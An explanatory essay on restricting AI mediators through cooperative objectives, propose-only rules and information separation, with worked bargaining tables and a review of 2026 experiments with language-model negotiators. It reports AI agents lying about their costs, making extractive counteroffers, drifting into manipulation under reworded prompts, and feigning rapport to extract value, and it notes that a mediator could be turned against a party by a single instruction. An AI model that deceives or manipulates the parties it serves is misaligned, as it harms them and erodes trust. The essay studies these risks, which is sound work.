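# Restricting AI mediators to cooperative objectives, proposals and separated information

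## What the restrictions are and what they are meant to prevent

An AI mediator is a program that helps two or more parties reach an agreement without being one of them. Human mediators have long done this for governments at war and for unions and employers, and much of their skill lies in knowing what each side would settle for.

Programs have started to take part in mediation because software already does some of the bargaining. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) describe how about seventy Anthropic employees told AI agents in December 2025 what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 on their own. A mediator is still needed even if each agent is loyal to its owner. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents faithfully serving different people can still come into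 conflict when those people's interests diverge.

A mediator has to predict how the parties will behave, but the same predictions could help one party take advantage of the other. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $500 for something but would pay up to $1,000 if she had to. A mediator who knows this and the seller's lowest price can tell whether a deal is possible and suggest one, but a seller who knows the buyer's limit has an incentive to ask for $1,000.

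Designers can restrict an AI mediator in three ways to make its predictions help the parties. They can give it only a cooperative objective, so it looks for agreements that are good for everyone. They can make it propose-only, so that the agreements it proposes take effect only if the parties accept them. And they can impose information separation, under which the mediator may know each party's values but no party receives a model of another.

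### One table of predictions, several deals

A planner is any procedure that picks an action by predicting its results. It has a set of options, a counterpart model and a scoring rule. The planner uses the counterpart model, which might be a list of prices or a neural network trained on past negotiations, to predict what another party values and how that party will respond. The scoring rule gives each predicted outcome a number, and the planner picks the option with the highest number.

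The planner does settlement search if its scoring rule rewards agreements that are good for all the parties together, and adversarial search if the rule rewards one side's gain given the others' predicted responses, even at the others' expense.

For example, trader A holds 3 units of good X and 1 of good Y, and trader B holds 1 of X and 3 of Y. A values a unit of X at 45 and a unit of Y at 55, so A slightly prefers Y. B values X at 95 and Y at 5. These numbers come from a market that Erdogan and colleagues built for an experiment with language-model traders.

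If the talks fail, each party keeps what it holds. This outcome, called the disagreement point, is worth 3 × 45 + 55 = 190 to A and 95 + 3 × 5 = 110 to B. If A instead gives 3 X for 3 Y, A ends up with four units of Y, worth 220 to A, a gain of 30. B ends up with four units of X, worth 380 to B, a gain of 270. Six of the possible whole-unit trades leave both better off.

| A gives, for | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Product |
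|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 | 8,100 |
| 2 X for 3 Y | 75 | 175 | 250 | 13,125 |
| 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 | 9,600 |
| 2 X for 2 Y | 20 | 180 | 200 | 3,600 |
| 1 X for 2 Y | 65 | 85 | 150 | 5,525 |
| 1 X for 1 Y | 10 | 90 | 100 | 900 |

A planner with the welfare-maximising objective scores an agreement by the sum of the parties' gains, so it chooses 3 X for 3 Y. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the gains over the disagreement point:

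$$(u_A - d_A) \times (u_B - d_B)$$

For each party, *u* is the value of the agreement and *d* is the value of disagreement. Only agreements that leave neither party below *d* count, since otherwise two losses would multiply into a positive score. In this trade, exchanging 2 X for 3 Y gives the highest product. A product shrinks quickly when either factor is small, so the lopsided 30 and 270 does worse on this measure than on the sum.

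A planner that works for A alone looks for the trade with the highest figure in A's column that B will still accept. That trade is 1 X for 3 Y, which gives A 120.

The options and the predictions about B were the same in all three cases. The planner that looks for a settlement and the planner that extracts concessions from B differ only in which column they use.

The cooperative columns are not neutral. The welfare-maximising deal is also B's favourite, because no trade that A would accept gives B more than 270. An agent who cared only about B's gain would have proposed the same trade. A gets only a tenth of the total, and might reasonably question whose side the mediator is on. The mediator is on everyone's side, but that does not help A much.

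The sum also depends on the units. If A's values are written as 450 and 550, A's preferences stay the same but all of A's gains grow tenfold. The trade with the highest sum is then 1 X for 3 Y, which is A's favourite (1,200 + 80). The trade with the highest product is still 2 X for 3 Y, because every product in the table also grows tenfold. Erdogan and colleagues avoid the problem by making each trader's two values add up to 100. Outside a designed market, someone has to decide how one party's gain compares with another's, and that decision affects the result.

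Both objectives also leave out anyone outside the mediation. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) warn in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that better cooperation can harm those outside the cooperating group. For example, sellers who collude on a price are cooperating at their buyers' expense. A mediator that faithfully pursued the sum of two sellers' gains could help them collude.

### What each restriction blocks

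The cooperative objective restricts the mediator's scoring rule so that the mediator does not search for deals that benefit A at B's expense.

The parties may still plan against the mediator. Suppose it has to ask them for their values, and A claims that a unit of X is worth 85 to it when its true value is 45. The mediator will believe that A loses by any trade in which it gives up more than one X. Of the remaining trades, 1 X for 3 Y has the highest sum, so an honest welfare-maximising mediator proposes the same deal that an adversarial planner for A would have chosen. Economists have long studied this general problem in mechanism design, which looks for rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth. Dafoe and colleagues note that the theory contains several impossibility results, along with "islands of possibility" where preferences have a convenient structure.

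The propose-only rule applies after the search and guarantees each party at least the disagreement point, provided the party can tell what a proposal is worth to it. A planner that worked for A and could act without consent would take B's 3 Y and give nothing, so A would gain 165 and B would lose 15. If the planner could only propose this, B would refuse.

But all six trades in the table pass the test. If B cares only about ending up better off, it will accept 1 X for 3 Y and gain 80, even though gains of 175 and 270 were possible. The veto guarantees each party a minimum but doesn't determine how they divide the gains above it. If the parties see one proposal at a time and know little about each other, the mediator decides that division for them.

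Information separation limits who holds a model of the counterpart's preferences. If A learned that B values X at 95 and Y at 5, A could work out the table, see that B would still gain from trading 1 X for 3 Y, and refuse any other trade. Under separation, A knows only its own values, 45 and 55, and has to guess how much it can demand.

Some leakage is unavoidable. If the mediator proposes 1 X for 3 Y and B accepts, A learns that B values one X more than three Ys. A more serious weakness is that separation does not constrain the mediator, which holds both counterpart models and could therefore do the most damage if it had a different scoring rule. This is a reason to combine the restrictions. Separation stops A and B from modelling each other, the objective is supposed to stop the mediator from misusing what it knows, and the veto limits the loss if the objective fails.

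### In use, under change, in knowledge

Whether a restriction "works" is ambiguous, and a good deal of disagreement about AI mediators comes from running different senses together.

A restriction holds in use if the deployed system does not plan against the parties. It holds under change if it would take much work to turn the system against a party through a new instruction, a new reward or further training. It holds in knowledge if the system never learned what it would need for adversarial search.

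The planner in the trade scores deals by the Nash product, and it passes in use. It fails badly under change, because changing one line of code to score deals by A's gain instead would make it A's agent. It also fails in knowledge, because its table already contained A's best deal.

In a simple trade, a mediator can have enough information to propose a deal that benefits both parties but too little to exploit either of them. Suppose A holds X but prefers Y, B holds Y but prefers X, and the mediator is given only these rankings. Every one-for-one swap benefits both, so the mediator can confidently propose 3 X for 3 Y. It cannot tell whether B would accept 1 X for 3 Y, because that depends on how strongly B prefers X. For the same reason, it cannot find a fairer division such as the Nash bargaining solution.

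The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, makes a related distinction in its call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, between capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Holding in use concerns propensity, holding in knowledge concerns capability, and holding under change concerns how firmly the propensity is fixed when the system has the capability.

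A model's propensity to manipulate may not be very firmly fixed. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, gave seven language models ten invented local disputes, over matters such as a bike-lane redesign or the site of a shelter, and had another language model score the answers on a five-point scale. When a user asked for a strong statement for one side that was open about another group's main concern, the models were hardly manipulative, with average scores of 1.0 or 1.1. When the user instead asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for the opposition, the manipulation score across all the models rose by 1.17 points and the score for preserving dissenting views fell by 1.67.

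The individual results are more worrying than the average. Claude Haiku refused or redirected every openly manipulative request, in which the user wanted to fake a consensus, but its score rose from 1.0 to 2.6 on the milder request. Someone who tested only the openly manipulative request would have called it safe. A short standing instruction to preserve opposing concerns helped, lowering GPT-5.4's score from 2.1 to 1.3. The exact figures deserve little weight because this was a small pilot with synthetic scenarios and no independent human judges, and the main judge was a Claude model. But changing only the wording of a request shifted the models in the same direction in all seven cases.

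Limiting what a mediator knows would be a stronger protection, if a designer could achieve it. To plant a false belief on purpose, an agent has to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Psychologists call this understanding theory of mind, and any model of a counterpart that is more than superficial includes some of it. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), an experiment with AI models that handle both images and text, illustrates the link in its design. An agent that acts on its own preferences, without considering how a watcher will interpret its actions, cannot deceive. When it competes, it heads for the box with the reward. An agent that represents the watcher's beliefs sends the clearest signals it can when it cooperates and misleading signals when it competes. The researchers wrote these behaviours into the conditions of the experiment, so they are not evidence of what a system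 will learn by itself.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that an older GPT-3 model failed to carry out deception strategies even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 managed them. The cause is unclear. The survey mentions larger models, memorised data and newer training methods as possible causes, none of which is an attempt to teach deception. Earlier language models were therefore limited by what they knew how to do, at least for deception, and that limit seems to have disappeared as a side effect of improving them.

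### Whether cooperative skill is a separate skill

Some researchers who study cooperation in AI think developers can build cooperative skills ahead of harmful ones, while others think the two are the same skills.

The hopeful position borrows from differential technology development, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. The usual example is that it is better to have seat belts before fast cars. Jesse Clifton, who works on the causes of conflict involving AI systems, and Sammy Martin gave a talk on how to motivate and measure differential progress in the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022).

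Dafoe and colleagues suggest several skills that may favour cooperation. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, since a listener can ignore them if they keep leaving it worse off. Others are commitments that need several parties' consent, such as contracts, and devices that help honest people more than liars, such as reputation systems and trusted mediators. The propose-only rule shares features with the first two, because a party can ignore a proposal and nothing binds without consent. The restrictions can therefore be read as an attempt to build something on this list. However, a mediator fits the list only if it is trusted, and the restrictions are supposed to make it trustworthy.

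*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, states the pessimistic position most plainly. It says that credible commitment supports threats as well as promises, theory of mind supports manipulation as well as understanding, and punishment can serve extortion as well as uphold norms. It applies the same point to essentially every capability that gives influence over others, and adds that a misaligned AI system with such capabilities would be much more dangerous than one without them.

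Dafoe and colleagues are hopeful on balance, but they make some of the best arguments for this side. An agent that learns to recognise honesty in others and to appear honest itself has learned most of what it needs to lie well. They also suspect that strong competition between groups is a good way to teach cooperation, in which case the same training would produce both the wanted skill and the unwanted one.

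The camps overlap a good deal. The Foundation funds research on whether differential development is possible, and its course says it is not yet clear what this would mean for cooperative AI. *Cooperative AI*, a post by a member of its staff, concedes that deception and extortion also require understanding, communication and commitment. The post argues that others are developing these capabilities anyway, so the useful work is to study them and tilt the balance towards cooperation. That is a fair reason to do the research, but a weaker one for trusting any particular mediator.

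Dafoe and colleagues argue that harmful gains in skill often cancel out, much as chess lessons for both players leave the balance between them about where it was, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They therefore hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill make people better off on the whole. A mediator under information separation does not meet the "widely shared" condition, because by design it knows things about each party that the other does not. If it acts against one of them, that party has no matching skill to offset the mediator's.

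*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tries to measure the gap between the two kinds of skill directly, with an index that compares the payoffs of aggressive and cooperative strategies written by language models. A value near 1 means that both earn about the same. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.454, so its aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Prompting the models to refine their own strategies raised the index in all four models tested, up to 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index is an imperfect measure of skill because it records payoffs in a particular game, where even skilled aggression can earn little because opponents retaliate. If it does reflect skill, the result suggests that a lead in cooperative skill may not last, since a prompt alone narrowed the gap.

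Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, reject the terms of the dispute. They see cooperation as a process in which several parties, each adapting to the others, settle on one of many possible stable arrangements, rather than as a capability that can be developed early or late. They criticise AI research for treating other agents as objects to predict and patterns to exploit, and argue that such exploitation undermines itself because the others change their behaviour until the old predictions fail. Their position paper relies more on argument than on experiment, but A's false report of 85 is a small example of what they describe. The mediator's counterpart model became inaccurate once A had a reason to mislead it, although the mediator itself had not changed.

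## A welfare-maximising mediator in simulated markets, 2026

The trade between A and B in the last section comes from an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues that put all three restrictions on one mediator. They mainly studied how much AI agents should learn about each other before they trade, and in most of their tests the agents negotiate directly. The mediator appears in a short appendix. The direct negotiations are also relevant here because they show what the same models do with the same information when each pursues only its own gain.

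A party to a deal can use information about its counterpart for value discovery (finding trades that create gains for the people involved) and for value capture (securing a larger share of those gains for itself). Settlement search discovers value. Adversarial search must also discover value, but it then tries to capture as much as the other side will tolerate.

### The traders

Ten models took part: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 from xAI. In the trading game, two copies of one model, A and B, face each other. Each starts with two to six units of one good and one unit of another, and prefers the good its counterpart has more of. Both can see who holds what. They take turns for up to eight messages, in which they can talk, accept the current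 offer or replace it with a new one. Neither may make more than three offers. If the messages run out without a deal, both keep what they started with.

The prompt makes each trader an adversarial planner, almost exactly as the last section defined one. The trader must compare possible trades systematically, calculate what the counterpart would gain from each serious candidate if it has the values needed, and seek the best trade for itself among those the counterpart will probably accept. One line reads, "Counterpart utility matters only for predicting acceptance."

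Every model played the same 90 markets under three conditions: traders knew only their own values, they also knew which good the counterpart preferred, or they knew the counterpart's exact value for each good. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by its total gain as a percentage of the largest total possible in that market.

In these markets the ranking is already enough to find the best trade. Suppose A gives *x* units of X for *y* units of Y. Each trader's two values add up to 100, so moving a unit of X from A to B raises the total by the same amount as moving a unit of Y from B to A. If that amount is *d*, the total gain is

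$$d \times (x + y)$$

and it is largest when each side hands over everything it has plenty of. This full swap is a one-for-one trade, so, as in the last section, rankings are enough to know that both sides gain. The exact values add nothing to discovery here, but they do show a trader how much less it could give and still get a yes.

### What exact values did to direct negotiation

The table gives realised gains as a percentage of the maximum, for the trading game and for auctions that the researchers ran separately.

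| Setting | Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly the best trade from rankings alone, so exact values could only help them claim a larger share, and the total gains from their trades fell. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had missed more than a quarter of the available gains, and exact values helped them find better trades. This is consistent with Liang and Xu (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between language models, in which capability determined how much value the agents created.

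Erdogan and colleagues traced part of the damage to "extractive" counteroffers. By their definition, these raise the proposer's gain but lower both the counterpart's gain and the total gain, compared with the offer they replace. In the trade table, for example, if A had answered an offer of 3 X for 3 Y with 1 X for 3 Y, A's gain would have risen by 90 and the total would have fallen by 100.

The researchers sorted the markets by which trader had more room to make extractive counteroffers. In the 30 markets where B had more room, GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with rankings and 1.50 with exact values, while Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.63 to 1.13. For GPT-6 Sol, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and cut A's by 22.5, so B gained about half of what A lost.

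The number of such offers doesn't determine how well a model does overall. With exact values, GPT-6 Luna made more of them in every group of markets but still had higher totals, because the gains from better proposals were larger than the losses from haggling.

When the agents bargain over a single item there is nothing to discover except whether a deal exists. A seller with cost *c* and a buyer with value *v* haggle over a price *p*, and any price they agree on produces the same total gain, *v* − *c*. The score here is the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split earns 1 and no deal earns 0:

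$$\frac{4(v-p)(p-c)}{(v-c)^2}$$

For scale, a two-to-one split scores 0.89 and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.19.

With four messages, exact values raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3% but cut the average score of its agreements from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, they raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but the score of its agreements fell from 0.89 to 0.17. The best offer in Grok 4.7's negotiations averaged 0.97, so one of the copies usually offered a nearly even split at some point, but they settled on something else. Other models did better with more messages. At six messages, exact values improved the overall score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, which rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

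In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price without seeing the others'. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Exact values lowered total gains for nine of the ten models. The agents still ranked themselves correctly, and the pairs they formed could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so pairs that would have gained from trading did not trade.

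Hiding exact values from everybody works with two goods, because rankings suffice, but fails with more. Erdogan and colleagues built twelve markets with ten goods each, in which some transfers destroy value and giving away everything one has plenty of achieves only 43–72% of the maximum. Revealing exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's about the same. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Most real negotiations that need a mediator involve many issues, so the ten-good result is probably the better guide, though it comes from a small set of markets.

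Traders can also learn about each other by talking. When they started knowing nothing about each other, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total gains by 30.6 points, compared with 2.8 points when they started with each other's exact values. Separating information therefore has less effect if the parties can talk to each other freely.

Agents may learn false information through bargaining. In one session, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down an offer of 25 and told the buyer that this was below its cost. It wrote in its private notes that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 and that it should push for more. The buyer, a copy of GPT-5.1, concluded in its own notes that the cost was probably above 25, and the talks failed although the item was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The researchers caution that one conversation does not establish an intent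 to deceive, though the prompt mentioned only the seller's payoff, not lying.

### The mediator

Erdogan and colleagues tested mediation by adding a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two traders' total gains. The mediator could only make proposals, which A and B, who still pursued their own gains, each accepted or rejected privately. It received the information about each trader that would otherwise have gone to the other. They ran this test with four of the models on the 30 two-good markets in which B had more room to extract.

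With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum total gain. When the four models negotiated directly, all of them did worse with exact values than with rankings. The contrast is sharp, but it would be weaker for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.3. They did better with exact values even when they negotiated directly, both in this group of markets and in the others, so a mediator would have had smaller losses to prevent.

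When the mediator had only rankings or no information about values, direct negotiation produced higher totals than mediation. Erdogan and colleagues explain this by the traders' ability to learn from each other as they talk, while the mediator is limited to the information it was given. This explanation makes sense when nobody knows the other side's values, but it is less convincing for rankings, which are enough for a mediator to find the full swap. Either the mediators failed to find it or the traders turned it down, and the published totals do not show which.

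Direct negotiation and mediation differed in the decision-maker's objective, its prompt, how the parties communicated and who received the information. The researchers therefore recommend comparing whole designs rather than attributing the improvement to who received the information.

The caution applies most strongly to separated information. A trader can't make a counteroffer to the mediator, so it couldn't extract anything from its counterpart even if it knew the counterpart's exact values. Showing traders the values the mediator sees might have changed nothing. A run with informed traders would test this, but the appendix reports none.

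*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) also found that groups did better with one agent serving everyone than with a separate agent for each user. This held in all four of its environments, in which simulated users shared something, such as a compute budget or a group food order. An agent that serves everyone presumably also hears from everyone, so it is again hard to tell whether the shared objective or the shared information explains the difference.

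### Who gets the gains

A total near the maximum is a poor guide to how the two sides fared. In all 30 mediated markets, B has the milder preference between the goods. B therefore has more room to extract, because A wants the swap badly enough to accept poor terms. But B's milder preference also means that the full swap gives B the smaller share of the gains, as it gave A in the trade table. Calculated from the values Erdogan and colleagues publish, B's share at the maximum is 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on the market, and 23% on average.

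The paper reports the total gains from the mediated trades but not how they were divided. These markets are small, and moving even one unit fewer reduces the total by at least 8%, so a mediator that came close to the maximum must have proposed the full swap nearly every time. B must also have accepted it nearly every time, usually for much less than half of the gains.

The mediator also started with a large advantage because the experimenters gave it the true values, which a mediator outside the laboratory would have to ask for. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) uses a theoretical model to compare a mediator who sees the parties' private information with one who must get them to reveal it. It finds that, for a class of games, having to ask strictly lowers welfare unless sharing no information was already the best policy. One remedy it considers is to have the parties decide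 whether to give the mediator access to their private information before they learn it themselves, when they do not yet know what they would want to hide.

Some language models seem more likely than others to answer honestly. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction whose rules make it best to bid one's true value. One of their two models bid its true value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of them, though its bids were close to its true value and the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most.

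Agents may also not know how much their owners value things. In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic had agents trade books for its employees after a five-minute chat with each of them. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get half. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a chat, but found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners. The mediator did better than direct negotiation only when it had exact values, so this lack of information is a serious obstacle to using one like it.

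### One instruction apart

In the simulated markets, the mediator did what the restrictions are meant to ensure. It did not plan against either trader, the traders did not have to learn each other's values, and total welfare was high.

The experiment shows that the welfare-maximising mediator fails the test of knowledge. The mediator and the traders are copies of the same model, and a model that extracts concessions when prompted to maximise its own gain can still do so when prompted to maximise the total gain. The mediator also needs exact values to reach a good settlement, and GPT-6 Sol used those values to more than double its extractive counteroffers.

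Erdogan and colleagues did not test how hard it would be to turn the mediator against a party. The only safeguard they describe against this is the mediator's instruction.

The published values allow an estimate of what the veto would let through. If the mediator were instructed to maximise B's gain, and A accepted any trade that left it better off, B's average gain over the same 30 markets would rise from 23% to 49% of the maximum total, and A's would fall from 77% to 17%. A third of the possible gains would be lost. A might refuse some of these trades because it disliked the terms, even though each would leave it better off than the disagreement point.

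The proposer in the two-message version of the bargaining game is in a similar position, but works for itself. It names a price, and the other side can only accept or refuse. Among GPT-5.1's agreements with exact values, sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did, which gives some idea of how much power the only proposer has.

People who accept a bad deal may not notice that it is bad. In its marketplace of December 2025, Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions in which some employees had a weaker model as their agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and for $38 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the people with weaker agents did not know they were getting worse deals. To judge whether a proposal is fair, a party needs to know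 what else was possible, and when information is separated, only the mediator knows that.

Other AI mediators are built in similar ways. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people playing sellers argued with an AI buyer while a mediator watched and could step in. One OpenAI model decided when to intervene, and a larger one wrote the messages. The mediator was prompted to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

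A negotiation contest that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran with AI agents designed by people in over 40 countries shows more clearly how much such a sentence can change. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release, describes one agent whose designer wanted "ruthless tactics" and which did badly even for itself because other agents kept walking away. Another, called Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all, and also to use everything it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It reached agreements, created value, took a good share and left its counterparts satisfied. This is worrying for mediation, because a mediator's main work is to listen sympathetically, and the counterparts had no obvious reason to object to a sympathetic listener that was also working against them.

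In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that a much larger share of the gains in simulated markets went to consumers when agents had social-preference objectives, which give weight to others' outcomes. The objective affected efficiency more than institutions such as reputation did. This further supports restricting mediators to a cooperative objective, but it also means that replacing the objective would undo most of the benefit.

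When Anthropic re-ran its book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the December market, too, asking for a friendly or an aggressive agent barely affected the results, except that aggressive sellers opened at higher prices. But the December instructions were about manner, and every agent still worked for its owner. Telling a mediator whose gains to pursue is a different kind of instruction, and the closest evidence of its effect in Erdogan and colleagues' data is the difference between their mediator and their traders.

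## Nash bargaining when the parties can hurt each other

In Erdogan and colleagues' simulated markets, a trader who refused every proposal kept the goods it started with, and nobody could take or damage them. In many real disputes, the parties can hurt each other, as when workers strike, employers lock them out, or a government shells a border town during negotiations.

Threats matter to a mediator because the Nash bargaining solution measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, so a party that can lower the other side's disagreement point can change the settlement. In the earlier trade between A and B, the solution without threats was 2 X for 3 Y, which left A 75 better off and B 175 better off.

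Now suppose B can spoil A's three units of X at no cost to itself, and will do so unless they reach a deal. A's disagreement value falls from 190 to 55. Giving 3 X for 3 Y now has the highest product, 165 × 270 = 44,550, against 210 × 175 = 36,750 for the old deal. Compared with the goods they started with, A gains 30 instead of 75 and B gains 270 instead of 175, even though B hasn't spoiled anything.

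### Given or chosen

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash deliberately left out such threats by considering only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. Failing to agree then naturally means that both people keep what they have. Nash scored that outcome as zero for each of them and took it as given. In his example, Bill and Jack barter belongings such as a book, a ball and a pen, and each goes home with his own if they can't agree. Nash also showed that if they can pay each other, and each values money in proportion to the amount, the solution gives both the same profit over no deal.

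Three years later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) dropped the consent condition and extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe his procedure as a competitive stage followed by a cooperative one. Each party first declares what it will do if the talks break down, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then choose the best joint plan and share the gains over that point. According to Rong and Roy, the parties announce their positions simultaneously, so neither can hear the other's threat first.

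Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten on the difference between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation itself determines what the parties get without an agreement. They are variable if each party can choose among several ways to retaliate and can commit itself to one.

If the parties can pay each other, choosing a threat is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let *s* be the largest total they can reach together, and let *d* be each party's value at the disagreement point. Equal profits mean that A gets

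$$d_A + \frac{s - d_A - d_B}{2} = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{d_A - d_B}{2}$$

and B gets the rest. No threat changes *s*. A therefore wants the gap between the two disagreement values to be as large as possible, and B wants it as small as possible. A threat that would cost A 2 still improves A's settlement if it would cost B more than 2.

### A team game and a fight

Kalai and Kalai turn this into a formula that works for any two-player game with side payments, meaning money that the players can hand over and value equally. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. If A and B stand for the two players' payoffs, every such game is the sum of two simpler ones:

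$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right)$$

The first is a team game, in which both players get the same payoff, so they pick the outcome where that payoff is highest. The second is a zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. Its value is what each player can secure against the other's best play. The coco value is the sum of the two results.

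In an example from Kalai and Kalai, only one player has a choice. She can decline, which leaves both with nothing, or sacrifice, which costs her $1 and gives the other player $3. The team game is worth $1 to each. The zero-sum game has a value of 0, because sacrificing would put her behind and so she declines. They therefore settle at $1 each, with her making the sacrifice and him paying her $2.

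Here is a game with real threats in it. A and B can each cooperate or harm the other.

| A | B | A gets | B gets | (A+B)/2 | (A−B)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| harms | cooperates | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| cooperates | harms | 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| harms | harms | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The team game is worth 5, which the parties get when both cooperate. In the zero-sum game, A wants the figure in the last column to be high and B wants it to be low. Harming gives A a higher figure whatever B does (3 rather than 0 if B cooperates, 1 rather than −1 if B harms), and it gives B a lower figure whatever A does. Both would therefore harm, which makes the zero-sum game worth 1 to A. The settlement is 5 + 1 = 6 for A and 5 − 1 = 4 for B, which they reach by both cooperating and B paying A 1.

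Neither side harms the other under this settlement, but the payment depends entirely on which side would do better if they harmed each other. To find the payment, a mediator has to work out each side's most effective attack and the other's best reply, which means doing adversarial search for both sides.

Kohlberg and Neyman give an example in which the settlement depends on more than the possible payoffs and what each player can guarantee itself. The four possible outcomes are (2, 1), (−1, −2), (−2, −1) and (1, 2). Swapping the players' names leaves this list unchanged, and the most that either can guarantee itself is 0. The settlement is still 2 and 1 rather than an even split of the total of 3, because the first player has a move that leads to one of the first two outcomes, both of which leave it 1 ahead, and the second player has no such move.

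Switching to a different solution wouldn't help either. Kalai and Kalai point out that the main solutions that allow variable threats, including those of Nash, Howard Raiffa and Selten, all give the same answer for two players with side payments and full information.

### What the mediator learns and what the veto protects

A mediator that computes the coco value can't pass the test of knowledge, because its calculation includes each side's best attack. This reveals little in a game with two options each, but in a dispute with thousands of possible moves, the mediator might find a way for A to hurt B that A had never thought of. Instructing the mediator to advise A would be enough to extract it. The proposal also reveals a little information. If B knows that the total is 10 and is offered 4, it can infer that the mediator calculated that B would end up 2 behind A in a fight.

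The veto also protects the parties less than it seems to, because it guarantees each of them only the disagreement point, which the threats have set here at 1 for A and −1 for B. If B refuses the payoff of 4, it gets −1.

B has good reason to resent this. If each party did what was best for itself, without threats, A would cooperate whatever B did, because 5 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. B would then cooperate too, because 5 beats 4, and they would get 5 each without a mediator. A mediator who proposes the coco value is asking B to pay for cooperation that B would have had for free if neither party made threats.

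The case for making B pay depends on whether A would really carry out its threat. A would lose 2 by doing so if B cooperated and 1 if B harmed it back, but the theory assumes that A can bind itself to do it. Rong and Halpern (2018), in *Cooperative Equilibrium*, cite evidence that people punish those who don't cooperate, even when they lose by it. They also describe the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. People typically refuse offers below about 30%, although refusing leaves them with nothing. So a threat may be sincere even if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, though a mediator would have trouble telling which threats are bluffs.

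The coco value at least ignores threats that would hurt the person making them more than the other player. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a player who can choose between (3, 3) and (0, 1). If she carried out a threat to choose the second outcome, she would lose 3 and the other player only 2, so the settlement stays at 3 each.

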